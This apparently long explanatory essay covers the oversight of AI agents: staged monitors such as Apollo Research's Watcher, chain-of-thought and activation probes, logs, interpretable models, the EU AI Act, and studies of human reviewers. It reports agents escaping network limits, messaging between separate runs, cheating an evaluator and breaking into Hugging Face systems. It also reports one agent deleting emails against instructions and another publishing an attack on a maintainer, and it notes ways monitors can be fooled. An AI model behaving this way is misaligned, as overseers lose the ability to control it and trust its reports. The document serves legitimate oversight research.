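Watcher is a commercial monitor from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Its real-time version, Watcher Live, checks coding agents in stages. The company produced the figures below, largely from its internal traffic.

When an agent proposes an action, such as running a command, Watcher gets the proposal and earlier parts of the transcript. Apollo Research found that more context almost always made the monitor more accurate, but reading the full transcript took longer and cost more. It recommends leaving out the results that tools return, such as the contents of a file, because they make up most of the text and removing them reduced accuracy only slightly.

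Fixed rules then approve or deny about 55% of actions outright. By default, for example, they approve actions that only read information. A fast, cheap language model reads the rest and escalates any doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions. A more powerful and expensive model then makes the final decision. On average, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, either by stopping it or by asking the user what to do.

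At these rates, the rules would settle about 550 of the company's 1,000 agent actions an hour. The cheap model would read the other 450 and escalate about 60 to the stronger model, which would block fewer than one an hour on average. A person who spent five minutes on each blocked action would have less than five minutes of work an hour, compared with the 84 people needed to review every action.

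The stages exist mainly to save money and time. If the stronger model costs 20 times as much per action as the cheap one, having it read all 1,000 actions would cost as much as 20,000 cheap readings. Working in stages takes 450 cheap readings and 60 expensive ones, which together cost as much as 1,650 cheap readings, or about a twelfth as much.

But the stronger model can't catch bad actions that the earlier stages let through. If the cheap model escalates 95% of the bad actions it reads, and the stronger model blocks 95% of those it receives, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. False alarms also fall, because both models have to be wrong before a harmless action is blocked. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they block only 0.25%. Setting the cheap model to escalate too much therefore makes sense, since the stronger one can clear the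 false alarms. Apollo Research describes its own settings this way.

Watcher's models score the severity of each action from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (catastrophic), and the user chooses the score at which blocking begins. Apollo Research advises never blocking actions that score 1 to 3 and always blocking those that score 9 or 10. The score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. Deleting a database, for example, scores lower if the user asked for it.

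The score also reflects what the action suggests about the agent. Reading a file of passwords does no damage by itself, but if the agent has just read a web page containing an attacker's instructions, it may well send the passwords to the attacker next. Watcher is designed to block the read in that case, which a price limit could not do. The drawback is that a large language model makes the final decision, and its workings are about as opaque as the agent's, so confidence in it has to come from tests of how often it is right.

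### What monitors can read

A monitor can use an agent's actions, its chain of thought and its internal activations. Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails, then deletes the log file that recorded the failure.

When an agent deletes a log file, the deletion is hard evidence of what the agent did, and a monitor can detect it without relying on anything the agent wrote. An agent also cannot harm anything outside itself without doing something that a well-placed monitor could see, even if that is only sending a message. But agents delete log files to tidy up as well as to hide things, and the command looks the same in both cases. Apollo Research found that its monitor did worse without the agent's own messages, which suggests that the messages contain useful information missing from the actions.

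An agent's chain of thought might show clearly that it intends to deceive, for example if it has written that the user must not find out about a failed test. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that the agent is honest. The chain of thought can also give earlier warning, because an agent may write out a plan many steps before its first harmful action, which leaves time for even a slow monitor to catch it.

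Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. There are far too many for a person to read, but a small program called a probe can learn to use them. Developers collect activations from passages that they have labelled, perhaps as honest or deceptive, and fit a weight to each number. For a new passage with activations *h*₁ to *hₙ*, a simple probe computes

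$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

The *w*s are the fitted weights and *b* is a constant. The monitor flags the passage if *s* is above a chosen threshold. This takes very little extra computation, because the agent's model has already produced the activations, and it doesn't rely on the agent to report anything.

However, a probe learns whatever feature separates the labelled examples, and that feature may be an accident of how developers collected them. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" had the same fault. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a closed model over the internet usually doesn't have. Tallinn and Ngo hoped that work on models' internals would eventually expose bad motives even in an AI whose behaviour looked exactly as intended, but they thought the methods of the early 2020s were far from able to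 identify deception in sophisticated models.

### Before or after the act

A monitor that has to approve an action before it happens must be fast, while one that reads the transcript afterwards can be slower. Apollo Research reserves blocking for harm that is immediate and hard to reverse. A monitor has to stop an agent before it sends private data to the public internet, because nobody can reliably get the data back. A check for security holes in new code can wait, as long as it happens before the code merges. A check for exaggerated research claims can come a few seconds or minutes later, which leaves time for a slower and more capable model to read them.

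Offline monitors can also look for patterns across many transcripts. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes a companion mode that searches the logs of an organisation's agents for recurring failures. One unnecessary request for access to a file may mean nothing, but the same request from fifty agents probably deserves attention. If somebody discovers a new kind of failure, an offline monitor can search old transcripts for earlier cases. It cannot undo those failures, though, and one reading Knight's orders that evening would have come too late.

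### The machine as first reader

No person has time to read all the reasoning that a busy agent writes, but a monitor can read it first and send a person one paragraph about one action. A 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal and business analysis, argues that the workings of the most advanced agents "can only be decoded by another machine". People would supervise the process instead of being a step in it, and would receive warnings like those that factory safety systems and laptop security programs already produce.

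A monitor can also use explanations that are too detailed for people to follow. But a person at the end of the process still needs a short account, so the monitor decides what to leave out. That person then relies on both the agent's explanation and the monitor's summary being accurate.

Sometimes no person reads the monitor's report. Apollo Research notes that Watcher can report a problem directly to the agent so that the agent can correct itself. This is quick and sensible for a minor slip, but an agent that is working against its user learns from the report what the monitor noticed.

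Designers also have to decide whether a monitor or a person has the final say when the two disagree. Etzioni and Etzioni suggest that a self-driving car could let passengers override it at will, but pull over and stop if they then drove dangerously. Their proposal still gives people an off switch for every operational and oversight program, but they admit they have no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

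A mistake at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 tested both automatic blocks and warnings that a person could dismiss on a single order. According to the FCA (2024), the UK's financial regulator, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares filled in the wrong field on an order form and created an order for $444 billion. The software responded with 711 warnings in one pop-up window, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which nobody could override. The trader dismissed all the others without having to read them.

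Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the order, including $248 billion stopped by hard blocks. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the order was cancelled. The automatic blocks worked on the part of the order they covered, but the warnings to a person failed. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped all of it, but Citigroup did not have one.

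## The case for keeping machines within what people can check

Explanations and monitors are both added to a machine without changing it. A more cautious view is that owners should change a system that people cannot check, or keep it out of that job. Bainbridge's advice to slow a computer to the pace of the person checking it was an early version of this view. Its supporters today want models simple enough to read, limits on how fast and how widely machines act, and a person responsible for each important decision. Someone can accept any one of these demands without the others.

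### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation in place of the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and readers cannot tell which decisions it gets wrong. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the rule that makes the decision.

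Rudin writes that complex methods often predict no better than much simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages, incomes and past convictions, once analysts have prepared the data well. She calls the usual objection to simple models, that they must be less accurate, a "myth", but her claim applies mainly to this kind of data.

Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

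Rudin adds that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, after working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. This is one researcher's experience, in fields where her claim should be strongest. The other side's evidence was also weak, since DARPA's graph of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability plotted no measurements.

One of her examples is a score for a released prisoner's risk of being arrested again within three years. A machine-learning program chose the factors and the points, but a person can work out the result by hand. A prisoner gets up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one point for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point.

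| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has a predicted risk of 50%, compared with 11.9% for a 45-year-old with the same record. A judge can see that age alone made the difference and ask whether that is fair. They can also see what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

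US courts have widely used a secret commercial score called COMPAS for the same kind of prediction. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

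On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports, a list of three rules was as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The program that found the list, CORELS, looks for the rule list *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

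Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible lists that trying them all could take longer than the universe will last, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the three rules matched a model that was secret rather than complicated. Her more relevant evidence is that interpretable models predict reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods do.

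Where an interpretable model works, people have less to check. A lender with 10,000 applicants can have its staff study one points-based scoring system thoroughly, then use a short program to confirm that every decision followed it, instead of having them read 10,000 explanations.

Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would make companies that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) complains that most people who use machine learning never do. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more skill and computation to build, that companies can lose profits by giving up a secret model, and that too broad a ban could drive useful firms away.

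The most serious reply is that many of today's systems do work that no interpretable model does comparably well. A lease or a computer program is not a table of meaningful features, and nobody has written a short list of rules that answers open-ended questions about either as well as a language model does. Rudin notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, but a language model has billions of weights. Her proposed ban would not cover a language model doing this work, because it applies only where an equally good interpretable model is available.

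Dividing the task can preserve part of the case for keeping machines within what people can check. A language model could read a loan applicant's bank statements and fill in her income and debts, and a published points score could then make the decision. The applicant could check both figures against her statements, so the opaque model would produce only output that is easy to check. This works much better for a loan decision than for an agent that has to work out for itself what to do next.

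### Limits on speed and scope

If a machine has to stay opaque, its owner can still restrict what it does. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving a machine less freedom on riskier tasks. It could act alone on routine work such as data entry. In moderately risky work such as content moderation, it could suggest decisions under compulsory human supervision. In high-risk work such as surgery, it could only assist, and people would make the final decision. Liu and Xu add that the human decision must take effect, so a doctor who disputes a diagnosis needs a way to change it.

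If people must approve every action that machines take, the number of reviewers limits how much the machines can do. Ten people who each spend five minutes on a review can approve 120 actions an hour, so a company whose agents could take 1,000 actions an hour would have to give up 88% of them. But if only irreversible actions needed approval, and these were 5% of the total, five people could review them while the agents did everything else at full speed.

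Irreversible acts deserve priority. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that if nobody can undo a decision, people control it only if they can prevent it before its effects become irreversible. Later remedies are also less dependable than they sound. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an automatic shutdown needs somebody to specify in advance which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. If an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, for example, a rollback can't get the list back.

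Sorting actions by type misses some dangers, because an agent can do serious damage through a series of steps that each look harmless or easy to undo. Most of Knight Capital's orders, for example, would have looked ordinary one at a time. Limits on totals, such as the amount an agent may spend in a day, are also needed.

An owner also has to enforce a limit outside the model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. According to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her instruction was only more text for the model to process. If the agent had not had permission to delete emails from her account, it could not have deleted them even if it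 ignored her instruction.

Limiting a machine to a narrow task limits the damage it can do, even when nobody understands why it failed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version, with better tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But in a trial at the Wall Street Journal, the vending agent bought live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000. The AI chief executive did not prevent this, but the losses stayed small because the agent was only running a vending machine.

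### Fixed rules and ordinary logs

Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed this year's incidents with AI agents, would rather rely on conventional security tools than on AI monitors. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports his worry that a malicious agent may try to trick another AI that it suspects is watching. Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that he wants detailed logs of what an agent does, analysed with tools that don't use AI.

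For example, a company might let an agent contact only a dozen internet addresses and block everything else. A log would record each attempted connection, and a simple program would compare the address with the list. The agent cannot persuade this program to make an exception, because the program reads only the address from what the agent writes. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, sees little new in the problem. Inc. Russia reports that he thinks companies should control agents by the same principles they apply to ordinary users' network access.

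Willison's main evidence is a series of incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings of a United Nations scientific panel. Agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Willison blames poor basic security and says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network activity closely enough.

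The same incidents show the limits of logs. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not realise what it meant until an audit in July, and nobody at Knight acted on its warning emails. A rule that blocked the traffic would have helped more than a record of it. But fixed rules tend to fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days, and a rule that covered only the old board would not have blocked it.

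Logs also get longer as agents do more work. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that recording every reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical, and that the record would be split among several companies. Willison could answer that logs of network traffic alone take up much less space, and that AI monitors are expensive too. Srikumar and Nguyen report that one kind of real-time AI check can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

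People can easily tell from a network log that an agent contacted a forbidden address, but working out why may take far more reading than they can do. When the evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments to examine. Its investigators had to use AI to read them, according to Hall and Thompson (2026) in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. So Willison's approach seems strongest for blocking clearly forbidden actions and weakest where someone has to judge what an agent was trying to do.

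### The price of going slowly

Limits reduce the speed that owners bought the machines for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work without supervision. The software company that He and colleagues studied gave up some human review to keep its speed.

Competition makes restraint harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale give a company strong reasons not to slow down.

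The proposed first step is deliberately small. AI companies would publish how long they take to build each system and how long they take to check it. If a company took three months to build each model and five to check it, everyone could see that checking was falling behind. Those proposing this acknowledge that publication alone would slow nobody down, but the first company to publish would lose little, and customers and regulators would have information they could act on.

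Common rules deal with competition more directly, because no one is put at a disadvantage by obeying a limit that binds everyone. This is one reason trading halts work. Rivals can also check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1987 by admitting each other's missile inspectors. Competitive pressure is therefore a good reason to doubt that voluntary limits will last, but a poor argument against limits in general.

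### Someone who can answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility would apply even if monitors were highly accurate. When a judge refuses bail, the defendant can demand reasons and appeal, and the judge can face discipline for misconduct. A monitor that approves a wrongful refusal has no duty to give reasons and faces no penalty for the error. Rosenbacke and colleagues include responsibility in their definition of control, which requires a person who can detect, challenge, stop and reverse a decision, and who has something to lose by failing to do so.

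AI agents can make it hard to hold anyone responsible for harm. Gardhouse and colleagues, including the legal scholar Noam Kolt, describe a problem of "many hands". One company trains the model, a second builds an agent on it, a third deploys the agent, and others supply its tools. When these parts combine to cause harm, each company may be able to blame another, and perhaps none will have enough of the record to show what happened.

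Sometimes there is nobody to ask about what an agent did. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free graph-drawing program downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a person can show that they understand it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes rejecting an agent's contribution under this policy. The agent then published a long attack on his character, and he did not know who owned the agent.

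Making a person responsible for a machine's decision can also go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers often require a person in the process without settling what that person is for, even though correcting errors takes different skills and powers from taking the blame.

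Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm. A clerk with five seconds to approve each decision is in that position. Anyone who has to answer for a decision needs the time, information and authority to change it, so the argument from responsibility supports slowing the machine down at least as much as it supports naming a person to answer for its decisions.

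One reply is that firms already answer for the automatic controls they choose. When Knight Capital's router failed, the SEC charged the firm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose AI screened applications, had acted as the employers' agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Air Canada and Workday cases and argues that a company can't escape liability by calling its AI agent unpredictable, because published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions.

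This reply defeats the strongest version of the argument, which requires a person to approve every act. Nobody approves each operation of a circuit breaker, but its maker and owner can still answer for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept something similar, because they want a named person to own the standing instructions that agents follow. By the same reasoning, a named person could own a monitor's settings, including how many bad actions it may miss.

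But legal liability comes after the harm, and compensation cannot undo an irreversible act. Liability also depends on finding the owner and proving what went wrong. The law is also unsettled. Blycha and colleagues report that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and they say it remains an open question whether a company should be liable for harm its agents cause even when it took reasonable care. A prisoner denied parole may also want somebody who can reconsider the decision, and fining the software's supplier does not provide that.

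### What the EU's AI Act asks of people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas law for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Many agents fall outside the category, and its boundary is unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

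The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state, but these requirements do not oblige a person to approve every decision.

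A short points score could meet these demands fairly easily, but agents fit them badly because Article 14 assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically possible. Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of providers and those of the organisations that use their systems. Providers must design for oversight, and the organisations must assign competent people with enough training and authority, but the Act does not clearly oblige the organisations to use the provider's oversight measures.

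These high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the delay largely to late technical standards, which they expected by the end of 2026.

A machine monitor could help meet Article 14, but probably not by itself, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". Gaube and colleagues, who wrote partly in response to the article, define oversight as a human activity that technology may support, and give automatic warnings as an example. A monitor could check for faults faster than any person could, and pause the system until someone looked at it. That person would still need to understand what the monitor tends to miss and have the power to overrule it. They would also need to check some of what it let through, because otherwise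 they would review only the cases it flagged.

It is uncertain how much of the work a company may hand to the monitor. If a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and the monitor stops one, a person can study that one carefully but will see almost nothing of the other 999. Gaube and colleagues would count reviews of a system's overall performance over days or weeks as oversight, alongside intervention in single decisions. Regulators may or may not accept that combination as effective oversight under Article 14, and they will not have to decide until the duties take effect.

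## Do explanations help people catch a machine's errors?

An explanation helps a checker if it leads them to reject more of a machine's wrong outputs, in the time they have, without rejecting more of the right ones. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right. A reviewer who catches 10 of the 20 errors but overrules 5 right answers makes 85 correct decisions. An explanation that made her more suspicious of everything might lead her to catch 15 errors but overrule 15 right answers. She would then make 80 correct decisions, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation. That could still be worthwhile if a missed error destroys a database and a false rejection only wastes a minute.

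People may like an explanation, or trust a system more because of it, without getting better at catching the system's errors. Even a rise in their accuracy may not show that they catch more errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight earlier studies in which people did better with an AI that gave explanations. In every one, the AI would have done better on its own. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them notice its errors.

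### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran their own studies, with 1,626 people, using AI systems that were only about as accurate as their users. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school entrance test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or a person had chosen. For the law-school questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument written by a person.

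People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to discount the AI's advice.

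Badly made explanations don't seem to be the reason, because highlights chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's. When the AI was unsure, showing people the case for its second-best answer made them agree with the AI less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

The law-school arguments resemble a language model's chain of thought more than the other explanations do, because they were in ordinary prose. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A reader has to do much of the work of answering the question to tell a sound argument from a plausible bad one.

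*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations that were certain to be true, because they showed people the model itself. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula's predictions. The shortest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula.

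Participants who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only a longer formula's predictions followed those, even though following the short formula would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared when the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The remaining experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they encountered the model, also found no difference.

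This result is a problem for supporters of interpretable models, because the formula is the kind of model Rudin recommends. But the participants were members of the public checking one prediction at a time. The formula did help the researchers, who could see from it that extra bathrooms would push the predicted price too high and used this to design the apartments that would expose its errors. Vetting a model before use involves the same kind of work.

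Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people would use explanations better if they were made to think first. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

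| Help given | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice and explanation, with a design to make people think | 57% | 27% |

The AI raised people's average score because it was usually right, but it made them far worse at the meals it got wrong. The designs that made people think recovered some of that loss without lowering the average. The experiment can't show how much harm the explanations did, because no group got the AI's advice without an explanation. The explanations were also poorly suited to revealing the AI's mistake, which was failing to recognise a food on the plate. They compared the carbohydrates and flavours of possible substitutes, but to catch the mistake people had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

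Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice, and participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one. Making people think also takes time. If agents take 1,000 actions an hour, a 30-second wait before each action adds more than eight hours of waiting to every hour of their work.

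### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that fits most of these results. People can accept the machine's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer, and they weigh the effort of each against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. In the earlier experiments, using the explanation to check the answer took about as much effort as doing the task, so many people accepted the answer unchecked.

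In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, people accepted wrong advice less often when they were given an explanation. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money, which suggests that they were choosing how much effort to make and had not lost the ability to doubt a machine.

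A simplified version of the account says that checking is worthwhile for the person doing it when

$$c < p \times L \quad \text{and} \quad c < d$$

Here *c* is the effort of checking with the explanation, *d* is the effort of doing the task alone, *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, and *L* is the checker's loss from a missed error. Suppose a model is wrong one time in ten, and a reviewer loses 30 minutes for each error she misses. She then loses 3 minutes on average by accepting an answer without checking it. If redoing the task takes 20 minutes, an explanation that lets her check the answer in 5 saves three-quarters of the work, but it is still not worth reading because checking takes longer than 3 minutes. An explanation that lets her check in 2 minutes is worth reading.

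If a better model then makes only one error in fifty, she loses an average of 36 seconds by accepting an answer unread, so the 2-minute check is no longer worthwhile either. Improving the model can therefore stop people reading its explanations, even though each remaining error does as much damage as before. The calculation also counts only what the checker loses. If a clerk approves a wrongful loan refusal, the applicant suffers most of the harm, so an employer who wants careful checking has to give the clerk a reason to do it.

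The warning about bathrooms in the apartment experiment fits this account reasonably well. Unlike the formula, it showed people where to look, so the relevant check took almost no effort.

A maze is a favourable test because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. Some professional work can be checked in a similar way. Suppose a tenant uses a language model to find out whether a forty-page lease forbids subletting. If the answer is yes, with a reference to clause 14, the tenant can read just that clause. But this check catches only some errors, because clause 14 will still look convincing if the answer omits an exception in clause 31. Other outputs, such as a forecast that a pupil will fail to graduate on time, cannot be checked quickly.

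The experiments all used simple models, simulated advice or short explanations. Today's language models write far longer and more fluent explanations, and more recent evidence suggests that people take shortcuts with them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. In another study it cites, experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

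The account about effort would predict these shortcuts. Anyone can see at a glance that an answer has citations, but checking whether the cited works support it may take an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations are necessary but argue that they are not enough, partly because people rarely study every detail and partly because the explanations can themselves be wrong.

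### Approving actions all day

The experiments on reviews and meals took participants about a quarter of an hour, but someone supervising a coding agent may answer its permission requests all day while trying to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. It differs from automation bias, which can lead even a rested person to accept a wrong answer on the first request.

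*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and found that the user's review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". The alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often people who turn off the requests come to harm.

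In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information to judge it. An agent might ask to run the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To check the request properly, the user would have to read the script. A list of the files about to change would take seconds to check, and would probably help more than a paragraph explaining the reason for the command.

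Even attentive reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had people label 125 agent actions as risky or not, and measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the reviewers scored 0.52. If chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. So when a reviewer seems to have missed a dangerous action, the cause may sometimes be a reasonable difference of opinion about risk. The paper also argues that a system that sends a person 500 actions a day uses up attention that one sending five would save, but its results on fatigue come from a model of reviewers, not from tests on them.

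Evidence from workplaces suggests that people check less as they get used to agents, but none of it comes from controlled experiments. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment roughly doubled as the load on each reviewer grew. Drawing on existing research and interviews with 14 experts, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Signals in the Noise* that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. This is what the account about effort predicts for a machine that is usually right, but it is expert judgement, not a measurement.

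People who approve requests one at a time can also miss errors that develop over many steps. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it, and that a small mistake can spread through later work.

Mitchell and colleagues make the larger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who let agents do the work get less practice at it, so they lose the skill they need to judge the results, and newcomers may never acquire it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators in 1983. The mechanism is plausible, but there is still little evidence that this is happening to people who supervise agents. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the research it cites is about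 other activities. For example, one preliminary study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine assess its results, whereas people using an agent have to decide whether to let it act and keep track of its plan while it carries the plan out. They may be right that this is harder, but practice might still help.

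The experiments support some of their proposed remedies. People could record their own judgement before they see the agent's, as participants did in the apartment experiment where the visible formula did no harm. Agents could ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and present finished work for review instead of interrupting at every step. Anthropic has gone further and built an automatic approval system for its coding agent. Organisations could also rotate reviewers, give them breaks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

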